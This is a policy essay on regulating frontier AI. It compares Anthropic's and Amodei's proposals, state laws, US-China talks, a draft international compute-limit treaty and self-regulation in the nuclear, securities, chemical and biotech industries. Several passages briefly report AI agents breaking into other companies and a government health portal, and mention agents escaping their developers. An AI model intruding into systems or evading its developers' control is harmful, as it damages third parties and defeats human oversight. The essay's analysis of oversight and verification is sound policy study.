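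The project also describes a simpler version for emergencies, a temporary pause in which companies would use all their computing power to serve customers. Inspectors would have less to judge, though companies could still prepare training data in advance or keep making their existing models more efficient.

The third method limits danger directly. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's chance of causing a catastrophe, and the law would set a maximum. The project's example is an average of about 1 percent a month for each of three companies. If the risks were independent, the total risk over 18 months would be about 42 percent, close to the project's own figure of 40 percent for the whole period. The project acknowledges that this is enormously high and compares the limit with the American aviation standard, which allows at most one catastrophic failure per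 billion flight hours.

A risk limit would reward a company for making its models safer, while a compute limit would slow careful and careless companies equally. But nobody can measure a 1 percent monthly chance of catastrophe with much confidence, and companies would press assessors for low estimates. The AI Futures Project adds that officials could more easily use a subjective standard than a compute limit to punish a company they disliked. Since two federal courts have disagreed about the government's treatment of Anthropic, Congress would be wise to start with limits on things inspectors can count, such as compute.

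| | Anthropic's June framework | Amodei's November principles | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 10²⁵ operations and large AI revenue or research spending | A frontier model that exceeds set levels of ability | A chosen level of AI ability |
| Who decides | A federal agency, relying largely on independent evaluators | A qualified agency such as CAISI | Government, with outside auditors or risk assessors |
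| Sanction | Fines, a ban on new releases, limits on existing models | Blocking of release, internal use or training | Penalties for breaking limits on compute, model use or risk |
| Appeal | Courts, through a fast process | A defined administrative process, with details left to Congress | Auditors can approve requests to keep safety results secret |

### The bills and the next Congress

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Most AI legislation had stalled by the end of November, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the July bill on antitrust had become law, and both will have to be reintroduced if they do not pass by early January.

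Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI, which Casar describes as AI too powerful for humans to control. The ban goes much further than Amodei would, since he considers even a pause infeasible and undesirable. Under the ban, someone would have to judge, before a model is finished, whether it will be too capable. Amodei's thresholds require a similar judgement, but a mistake would set a company back less if it could resume work after improving its safeguards.

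Amodei also asked Congress to pass three chip export bills, the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) says he wants them to strengthen controls on chips and semiconductor equipment. The bills would not create any of the five powers over American developers.

Democratic control of both chambers from January makes hearings and committee votes more likely, but most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate, and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. A bill that Trump opposes would therefore need many Republican votes. Amodei's plan also has few declared allies so far, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

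A narrower law on incident reports seems the most likely to pass, since it would not restrict training and would help the security agencies. Congress could attach it to a defence bill that the president wants to sign.

### What the states require, and what preemption would remove

States have already created some legal duties that Congress has not. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and protects employees who report dangers. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois will begin requiring independent audits in 2028.

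One state's law can give the whole country information, because developers publish their frameworks. But none of the three laws gives a state the power to approve a model, station inspectors in a company or limit training. The fines are also small. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, and a much smaller share for the leading developers.

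Congress can override state laws through preemption. Supporters argue that companies should not have to follow 50 different sets of rules. In 2025 some members tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years without passing any federal safety rules in exchange, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. A president cannot repeal state laws by executive order, but that December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

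The effect of preemption depends on its scope. If Congress adopted Anthropic's 15-day deadline and barred states from setting any other, New Yorkers would lose the 72-hour rule. A broad law could also remove the published frameworks, the whistleblower protections and the Illinois audits. If it did not replace them, developers would have fewer legal safety duties than they have now.

In June Anthropic said Congress should override state rules only if it passed a law at least as strong as the company's own framework, and only on the subjects that law covered. In November Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed every safety rule. Mowshowitz agrees on both points but would accept federal law overriding state law on everyday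 subjects such as deepfakes and the labelling of AI content.

A federal minimum would help coordination even if states kept the power to set stricter rules, because a company could not escape it by arguing that it was outside a state's reach. It would cost companies more than a single national rule, since they would still have to track stricter state laws. The extra cost may be acceptable while nobody knows which rules work, because legislators can compare the results of different states' approaches.

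### The case that existing law is enough

The Trump administration opposes compulsory licences for AI models and argues that law enforcement can deal with people who misuse them. Events in June support part of its case. The Commerce Department cut off two models within hours, and OpenAI delayed a third when officials asked. HSF Kramer describes the government's review scheme as a voluntary framework backed by the threat of immediate export controls. A regulator that had to follow published procedures and defend each decision in court might have acted more slowly. Congress could also choose the wrong thresholds and take years to correct them.

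But when officials use their leverage on one company at a time, without published standards, a cautious company has no assurance that its rivals will face the same treatment. That assurance is the main thing a law could add to voluntary promises. Existing powers also do little about accidents before release, such as the July break-in.

The administration also argues that strict rules would slow American companies and let China catch up. Amodei answers that tighter export controls would preserve enough of the American lead for companies to develop their models more carefully.

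## Why would pacing across borders need the US government?

An American law could slow every frontier developer in the United States, but developers in China would still be free to race. The American companies would together be the player in the payoff table that holds back while its rival races. This is why the July letter asked the US government to support an international effort, and why the third step of Amodei's plan falls to governments.

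### What companies cannot supply

American companies have no authority over foreign rivals. OpenAI could sign a contract with a Chinese developer, but the Chinese government could order that developer to break it, and an American court could do little in response. Only the Chinese government can bind China's companies, and it would expect the US government to bind American ones in return.

Companies also have no right to inspect a laboratory abroad. METR works inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. A treaty could require both governments to admit inspectors even if a company or ministry objected.

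A government that wanted to cheat would probably do so at an undeclared site. Finding that site could take satellites, informants and intercepted messages, which intelligence agencies use. A company can notice suspicious accounts on its own service but has little chance of finding a secret project in another country.

The Commerce Department decides which advanced chips American companies may sell to China. If one chipmaker refused to sell there, a competitor could take the orders. On 16 November 2026 the department tightened its rules, including those for overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

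### The objection that China would catch up

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the administration's dealings with China, said in November that the United States is ahead and "must stay ahead". *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes his reasoning that people use Chinese models for cyberattacks and that the best defence is for American companies to remain at the frontier.

The objection is strong when the danger comes from what a rival could do with a better model, but weaker when the danger is an accident. The United States was ahead when OpenAI's agents broke into other companies in July, and a larger lead would not have stopped them.

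How much the US would give up by slowing down depends on the size of its lead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated that if American developers paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop AI much smarter than humans from being built until researchers know how to make it safe.

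Supporters of pacing can reply that the United States should use some of its lead for safety. With a six-month lead, American developers could work at half speed for a year before a rival at full speed caught up. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would use up that lead after two or three models if it delayed each one by the full period. The real delay would probably be shorter because companies could keep working with older models. Chinese developers who copy American models would also have less to copy, which might slow China down a little, but nobody knows by how much.

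A second reply is to enlarge the lead through tighter chip controls, as Amodei proposes. The most advanced chip Chinese companies can buy with a licence is Nvidia's H200, which is not Nvidia's best. Bessent says they have ordered few because China is trying to build its own chips, though he thinks it is "probably many years behind" in them. He was defending his government's policy, and a country can be far behind in chips but close in models. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

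Chip controls can also make an agreement harder to reach. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule of 16 November. The two presidents met three days later. If the controls lead China to build a complete chip industry, the United States will lose some leverage and find it harder to know how many chips China has.

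The remaining reply is that the United States and China could agree to slow down together. Neither country would then lose ground to the other, but each would need a way to check that the other was complying. The agreement would also have to include other countries. Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States and China stopped, the next developer would catch up in a couple of years.

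### One design for an international agreement

The draft by Scher and colleagues goes well beyond pacing. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries that stops AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades, while people continue to use existing models. The rules for new training depend on how many computing operations it takes:

- The coalition would ban any training above 10²⁴ operations.
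- A developer would need approval and monitoring for training between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations.
- Anyone could train a smaller model without permission.

These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the ban would stop its developer from training a similar model. If current frontier models use about 10²⁷ operations, as the critic of Anthropic's framework said, the ban would begin at a thousandth of that. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities, and better methods let developers achieve more with the same computing power.

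The coalition would start its checks by looking for existing chips through sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, whistleblowers, intelligence and inspections of suspected sites. It would also track new chips as they leave the factory, which is practical because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to large data centres so they could check whether the chips there were running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later replace some of these inspections.

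Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 would take about a week to reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² operations and about two years to reach the ban's threshold of 10²⁴. Someone with a legal number of chips could therefore evade the monitoring rule quite easily, but breaking the ban would be slow.

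Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would have large drawbacks. People would lose the benefits of more capable AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections could expose secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. The agreement could also give governments new ways to exert authoritarian control, though they argue that the current course carries a greater risk of this. They also acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

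Whether those drawbacks are acceptable depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction unacceptable. Amodei expects an extra year or two of study to help a great deal, so he has less reason to accept a halt of decades.

A treaty that only slowed development would have smaller downsides than a ban but could be harder to enforce. A ban makes any very large training run a violation, while a treaty that allowed many such runs would require inspectors to distinguish the legal ones from the illegal ones.

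### What inspectors can count and what they cannot see

Chips and data centres are physical objects. A frontier developer needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and the data centres that house them use a great deal of electricity. A government can use satellites to watch a data centre being built, compare its power supply with the number of chips declared, and ask to count the chips.

Outsiders cannot use the same methods to observe how fast AI improves AI. Suppose two data centres have the same chips and run the same model, but in one the model answers customers' questions and in the other it designs better methods for training its successor. Neither is training a new model, so an inspector who checked only for training would approve both. The inspector would have to read what the model was working on to tell them apart.

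The results of this research are just as hard to find, because a new training method can fit in a small file. If a method halves the computing power needed for a given ability, a developer limited to 10²⁴ operations can build a model that used to take 2 × 10²⁴. Three such discoveries would let it build one that used to take 8 × 10²⁴. A limit on computing power therefore weakens over time unless governments lower it or also restrict research.

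The draft agreement would do both if necessary. Scher and colleagues say governments could draw on their experience of restricting research on nuclear and chemical weapons. But a country that designs a nuclear weapon still has to obtain uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can look for, while a developer with a better training method needs only chips that it may already own for lawful purposes.

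The table compares what a foreign inspector would need to check three kinds of limit.

| Limit | What an inspector could learn from chips and electricity | What an inspector would need from inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on large training runs | Whether the company has enough computing power to break the ban | Whether the chips are training a new model |
| Fixed share of computing power for safety research | The total computing power available | The purpose of each task |
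| Waiting period before a new model can help with AI research | Almost nothing | Records of how employees and other AI systems use the model |

Amodei's waiting period deals most directly with the process he fears, but it is the hardest of the three to verify from outside. An inspector would need access like METR's at Anthropic. Neither government is likely to give the other's inspectors that much access, because the inspectors could learn how to build a better model in their own country.

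### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments took a much smaller step during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said the next exchange would take place in November. Both governments said they would set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents.

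CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement did not use it. The two accounts match in substance, and neither mentions a limit on development.

Officials then held or scheduled several further exchanges:

- On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow down.
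- On 19 November Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.
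- The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from a Taiwanese news site. It says that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired the first round in September. It is unclear whether the November round took place.
- Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

Trump has made mixed statements about regulating AI. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails. At the Shenzhen summit he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reported. Yet after the summit he said of himself and Xi, "We both want regulations, moderate regulations for safety purposes". He promised to work with Xi on them but ruled out any that would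 destroy "trillions of dollars of value". On 20 November he announced "joint guardrails" but added that "whoever wins SI wins".

These statements are compatible if Trump wants safety rules that do not slow AI development. The statements do not support a joint slowdown. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but that does not commit China to slowing down either.

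The incident channel is useful even without a slowdown. Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, and a similar intrusion between the United States and China could look like a deliberate attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on. The United States has no lasting federal requirement to report such incidents, so Washington might have to rely on companies to volunteer the information it should share with Beijing.

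### Whether companies could go first

Companies could develop and test some of the methods before governments negotiate a treaty. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI are already trying out terms for access and publication. If American developers later agreed to limit how they use new models in research, their evaluators could learn which records reveal cheating. Negotiators would then have evidence about which methods work, though they would still have to adapt those methods for inspectors from a rival country.

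The exchange of testing practices that Bessent described could bring some of these methods to China. Gilad Abiri, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Developers in both countries could also try the same tests on open models such as DeepSeek-R1, so neither side would have to reveal secrets.

But pilots among American companies cannot test the hardest part of a treaty, which is detecting violations by a government that may hide a data centre and order its employees to lie. Embedded evaluators examine companies that have agreed to it, at sites those companies have disclosed. Governments would have to develop methods for detecting hidden violations themselves, starting with finding and tracking chips.

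Governments may need to start tracking chips before companies have finished their pilots. Scher and colleagues warn that the longer governments wait, the more likely chips are to spread and the more likely other companies are to learn to make them. A government that has not tracked chips from the start may never find them all, whereas companies can refine their evaluation methods later.

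## What do other industries show about private rules and federal backing?

Nuclear operators, securities dealers, chemical companies and biologists in the United States have made their own safety or conduct rules, with varying degrees of federal backing. Their records offer some evidence on whether arrangements such as the Accord can work. Economists also have a simple explanation for why companies agree to such rules.

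### Why a company accepts a voluntary rule

A company that refuses a voluntary measure may end up with a mandatory one. A company that cares only about its expected costs will accept the voluntary measure if its cost is less than the cost of the mandatory rule multiplied by the chance that refusing leads to that rule.

Suppose a mandatory rule would cost a company $100 million. If the company sees a 30 percent chance of the rule being adopted, it will accept a voluntary measure costing up to $30 million. If it sees a 60 percent chance, it will accept one costing up to $60 million. If it sees no chance, it will accept only measures that pay for themselves.

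*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models this idea. In the model, a regulator and a single polluting company can always find a deal that both prefer to waiting for legislation, and a greater threat of legislation generally makes the company clean up more. There is some evidence that real companies behave this way. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) found that companies released fewer toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation rose. It used membership of conservation groups as a proxy for the threat, but membership may also reflect customers and employees who dislike pollution, so the threat may not explain the whole effect.

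The condition assumes that one company's refusal is enough to trigger the rule. With several companies, each may hope that the others will satisfy the officials. Suppose five companies face the same 60 percent threat of a law. Officials will drop the threat if all five join a scheme, but if only four join, the chance of a law will be 10 percent. Each company then joins only if the scheme's cost to it, v, is less than 10 percent of $100 million, or $10 million. Yet all five would be better off in a scheme that cost them $50 million each than under the original threat.

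*Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) gives a worked example with a less gloomy result. Two identical companies each emit 10 units of pollution. The regulator wants to cut the total from 20 units to 16 and will tax both companies $4 a unit if they miss the target. The table gives each company's profit in dollars.

| | Company 2 joins | Company 2 stays out |
|---|---|---|
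| Company 1 joins | 96 and 96 | 84 and 100 |
| Company 1 stays out | 100 and 84 | 64 and 64 |

If only one company joins, it makes the whole cut itself and earns $84, which is more than the $64 it would earn under the tax. Each company therefore wants to join only if the other stays out. One of them does all the work, and the industry meets its target. With a stricter target of 12 units, the company that acts alone earns only $36, the same as it would under the tax, so the scheme may collapse.

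This result does not carry over well to AI. A company can make up for a rival's pollution by cutting more of its own, but extra care with Claude at Anthropic cannot make up for agents that escape from a rival. A voluntary scheme for AI therefore needs almost every frontier developer to take part, and free riding does the most harm to schemes that need such wide participation.

### When good behaviour weakens the threat

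Companies can also change p by lobbying against a law or by taking small voluntary steps before anyone asks them to. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* models the lobbying as a competition between an environmental lobby and a polluters' lobby to influence the legislature.

*Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) studies that second tactic. Suppose the chance of the $100 million rule is 60 percent, and the company spends $10 million on measures of its own. Officials now have less to gain from a law, so they put less effort into getting one, and the chance falls to 30 percent. If the company then refuses to do more, it has a 30 percent chance of paying $100 million in total and a 70 percent chance of paying only the $10 million. Its expected cost is $37 million, so that is the most it will agree to spend in total.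 Without the early spending, it would have agreed to as much as $60 million.

Fleckinger and Glachant conclude that such early measures leave society worse off if officials go on to negotiate a voluntary agreement. If officials can only legislate, the measures help, because they stay in place even when the law fails to pass. These results depend on the model's assumptions. If officials can influence how strict the law is but not its chance of passing, the early measures do not affect social welfare. Self-regulation helps in an earlier model, where officials offer a voluntary scheme only after trying and failing to legislate.

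Voluntary audits and embedded evaluators could likewise delay a law, because Congress would gain less from passing one. Anthropic is asking for a law anyway, but its rivals have less reason to if these programmes already reduce the pressure on them.

A voluntary agreement may also be a sign that p is already low. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argues that governments may use such agreements as weak tools when political opposition rules out stronger ones. The Accord fits this description, since it has no penalties and came from a president who opposes compulsory licences. A company that saw little chance of a law would sign such an agreement, but probably not a much stricter one.

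### Four industries compared

| | Who makes the rules | Sanction | Federal role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear operators, since 1979 | An institute that the operators fund | Pressure from other chief executives, then suspension | A separate regulator licenses, inspects and fines plants | Far fewer emergency shutdowns and accidents, by the institute's own figures |
| Securities dealers, since 1938 | A private association | Fines, suspension and expulsion | A regulator approves the rules and hears appeals | Routine discipline, but a long failure to stop dealers overcharging |
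| Chemical companies, since 1989 | A trade association | Expulsion, unused in the period studied | None within the scheme | Members cut pollution no faster than other companies |
| Genetic engineers, since 1974 | Scientists, then a federal agency | Loss of federal research money | The agency turned the scientists' advice into guidelines | No known outbreak, though the danger was probably smaller than feared |

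### Nuclear operators inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission concluded that meeting federal rules was not enough and that the industry should police its own, higher standards. The operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), every company that operated a commercial reactor in the United States had belonged to INPO from the start.

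About every two years, a team of 15 to 20 people inspects each plant. The team includes INPO staff and employees of other nuclear operators. They watch crews handle simulated emergencies, examine maintenance and judge the plant's managers. The company's chief executive then hears the findings in private, with a rating from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced safety margin). The next team checks whether the plant has fixed its problems.

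If a company does not respond, INPO takes the matter to the company's chief executive, then to its board, and can then suspend its membership. As of 2007, INPO had never needed to suspend a member. A suspended company would have trouble insuring its plants, because an insurer that the operators jointly own reads INPO's reports.

INPO has no legal authority over its members. That authority belongs to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses plants, runs its own inspections and can fine operators. The government therefore works alongside the private scheme, and the NRC and INPO have non-binding agreements on sharing information.

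Nuclear plants improved greatly under INPO, but it is hard to tell how much INPO contributed. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63 percent of the electricity it could have produced and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91 percent, and most had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Workers' radiation doses and accident rates had both fallen by a factor of seven. These are INPO's own figures, and every American operator belonged to it, so there were no nonmembers to compare. Federal rules also became stricter after 1979, and operators gained nearly three more decades of experience.

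Observers disagree about why the operators cooperated. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who wrote the main history of INPO, credits the NRC, which he called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO has twice given the NRC its assessment of a troubled plant, and in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown. Devanney, a blogger and harsh critic of the NRC, credits the Price-Anderson Act. Under that law, every operator has to contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's insurance covers, so each has a financial reason to worry about the worst plant in the country. Both explanations could be true, and in both the pressure on operators comes from federal law, not INPO's own powers.

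Working alongside a private inspector can tempt a regulator to do less. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, found that the NRC was not using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. In 1982, however, the NRC had cut one type of special inspection from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work. Over two years, it also chose not to issue about 12 safety notices because INPO had already warned the operators. The public did not get those warnings because INPO's notices, unlike the NRC's, are secret.

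INPO officials told GAO that publishing their reports would make operators less candid and push them to aim for minimum compliance. The same argument could justify keeping AI audits secret. The argument is more persuasive for INPO because NRC inspectors must read INPO's plant evaluations and the NRC publishes its own findings.

Two layers of inspection still missed serious faults. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. INPO called this a defining moment and told every plant to study how Davis-Besse had let safety slip. The Project on Government Oversight, an advocacy group, found in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) that the regulator, the NRC, had left some high-priority safety issues open for nearly 20 years.

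### Securities dealers regulate themselves under supervision

In 1938 Congress passed the Maloney Act, which let securities dealers form associations to regulate themselves under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The National Association of Securities Dealers was the only national association that ever registered for this purpose. In 2007 it merged with the enforcement arm of the New York Stock Exchange to become the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

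Joining was voluntary at first, but staying out was expensive because members could deny outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another. In 1983 Congress made membership compulsory for nearly all dealers who trade with the public. FINRA now oversees more than 3,000 firms and 600,000 people.

FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that makes and enforces rules for its industry. It submits proposed rules to the SEC, which generally has to approve them before they take effect. FINRA's staff examine firms and can bring disciplinary cases, which may end in a fine, a suspension or expulsion. A firm or broker that loses can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The government works alongside FINRA but also has authority over it, since the SEC can change FINRA's rules.

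Supervision also gives the scheme some protection from antitrust law. In Silver v. New York Stock Exchange (1963), the Supreme Court let a dealer sue after the exchange made its members cut off his private telephone lines, partly because the SEC had no power to review that decision. In Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange (1975), the Court dismissed a challenge to fixed commissions because the SEC had the power to supervise them and had used it. AI developers could not claim the same protection today, because no agency has comparable powers over them.

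The scheme's worst known failure involved prices. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz studied 100 heavily traded stocks on Nasdaq, where dealers could quote prices in eighths of a dollar. For 70 of the stocks, dealers almost never used odd eighths, such as 1/8 or 3/8. That kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. The association had failed to stop this, and in 1996 the SEC found that dealers had too much influence over it. The SEC made the association spend $100 million on better enforcement, and the dealers later paid investors about $1 billion to settle lawsuits.

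Misconduct by individual advisers persists under FINRA, though nobody knows how much there would be without it. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found in 2019 that about 7 percent of financial advisers had a record of misconduct and that past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. They could do this research because FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary records.

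The Constitution can also limit a private regulator's powers. In 2024, the D.C. Circuit ruled in a case brought by Alpine Securities that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. A private AI regulator that could order a model off the market would face the same objection unless a federal agency could review the order first.

### Chemical companies promise to improve

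In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14 percent of Americans viewed the chemical industry favourably, and most did not distinguish one company from another. The industry's main trade association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. Nash, who studied such programmes across several industries, found that trade associations impose them only where the public already distrusts an industry or thinks it unsafe.

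Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required a company to reduce its waste, for example, but not by any particular amount. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the result to the association, and no outsider had to check it. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes but had never done so, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

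In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether this worked. They used the toxic emissions reports that federal law requires factories to file, covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals and compared each facility with others of its size in the same line of business. The number of companies in the programme rose from 130 to 160 over the period.

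Companies that were dirtier than their peers were more likely to be members. In the main analysis, members also improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. They were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme had slowed members' improvement, but more confident that it had not sped it up.

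Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade, but the comparison with non-members shows that the programme probably did not cause the decline. The Accord will be harder to judge, because all but a few of the leading American developers have signed it.

King and Lenox studied only emissions and suggested that others study accidents. Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran found in 2013 that plants in the programme had fewer accidents than similar plants outside it. Companies may have followed the codes more carefully where a failure would hurt their own workers and shut down their plant. That gives some reason to hope that AI developers would follow voluntary rules too, since an escaped agent can also harm its own developer.

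Environmental law applied to the companies whether or not they joined the programme, and the federal government neither followed the programme nor replaced it. Antitrust law may have limited the association's power to punish members. The government's useful contribution was the emissions data that King and Lenox needed for their study. The association later replaced the codes and added a security programme with outside verification, its spokesman said in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King now says that effective schemes usually have impartial checks on compliance and rely on outside groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members.

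### Biologists pause, and the government takes over

In July 1974, eleven scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter about recombinant DNA, the new technique of joining genes from different organisms. They asked colleagues around the world to put off experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that inserted genes from animal viruses. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biology, to set up a committee and write guidelines.

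As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied with the voluntary pause on some recombinant DNA experiments. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the danger of each experiment. In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines that banned some experiments and assigned the rest to four levels of laboratory security. An institution that broke the rules could lose its NIH money. Companies did not depend on that money and followed the guidelines voluntarily.

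In this case the government replaced a private scheme with its own when the NIH's guidelines took over from the scientists' moratorium. Congress considered more than a dozen bills in the late 1970s and passed none, but the NIH could punish violations without a new law. Martin Cline, a doctor in Los Angeles, lost some of his federal grants after he treated two patients abroad with altered genes in 1980 without the required approval.

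No known outbreak has come from the research the guidelines covered, but that doesn't prove the guidelines prevented one. The NIH began to relax them in 1978 as evidence grew that most experiments were safer than scientists had feared, so there may have been few disasters to prevent. The NIH did show that an agency can loosen rules as knowledge improves, which matters to companies that fear a temporary limit will become permanent.

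In both the 1974 letter and the July 2026 letter, researchers asked the government for help with a danger in their own field. Unlike the AI researchers, the biologists paused their work without waiting for the government to act. They also had much less to lose by pausing. Their pause lasted seven months, few laboratories had mastered the technique, and nobody was selling a product made with it. Genentech, the first company to build its business on the technique, was not founded until 1976.

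### How well the comparisons fit AI

AI has one clear advantage over most of these industries because it has so few frontier developers. INPO had 27 members in 2007, Responsible Care had about 160 and FINRA has thousands. Six companies signed the Accord. Members of a small group can notice who is shirking, and each has more to gain from the group's success. The Nasdaq dealers are a warning, though, that companies that cooperate easily on standards may also cooperate easily against their customers.

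AI differs most from nuclear power in lacking shared liability. When OpenAI's agents broke into other companies in July, no law made Google or Meta pay for part of the damage. AI developers share a reputation to some extent, but so did chemical companies, and that was not enough to make members of Responsible Care clean up faster. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect a shared reputation by changing what the public believes without fixing the problem. Publicity would do less to protect companies that had to help pay for a rival's accidents. Congress would have to create that liability, for example through the compulsory mutual insurance that some researchers have proposed.

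Insurers could then charge AI developers more after a bad report, as the nuclear operators' own insurer does with INPO's reports. But to set a price, an insurer needs to know how often accidents happen and how much they cost. Reactors had been running for more than 20 years when INPO began. Insurers have little experience with AI agents that attack other companies, and none with the catastrophes that worry Amodei.

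The lack of agreed measures makes every kind of oversight harder. Nuclear inspectors can count emergency shutdowns, and King and Lenox could count pounds of arsenic, but outsiders have no comparable figure for how much safer one AI company is than another. Researchers who scored the 2023 AI pledges had to rely on what companies chose to publish. A federal duty to report incidents in a standard form would be the closest equivalent to the emissions reports, and it would be useful even if Congress did nothing else.

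INPO also had far more resources than today's AI evaluators. Its 2007 budget was $81.6 million, about eight times what CAISI receives now, and it had around 360 staff. It could also borrow experts from every operator. Electricity companies in 1979 mostly had local monopolies, so an engineer from Ohio who inspected a plant in Georgia was not helping a competitor. OpenAI would be much less willing to let Google's engineers examine its next model. INPO kept its members cooperating after many states opened their electricity markets to competition, but by then it had been running for about 20 years.

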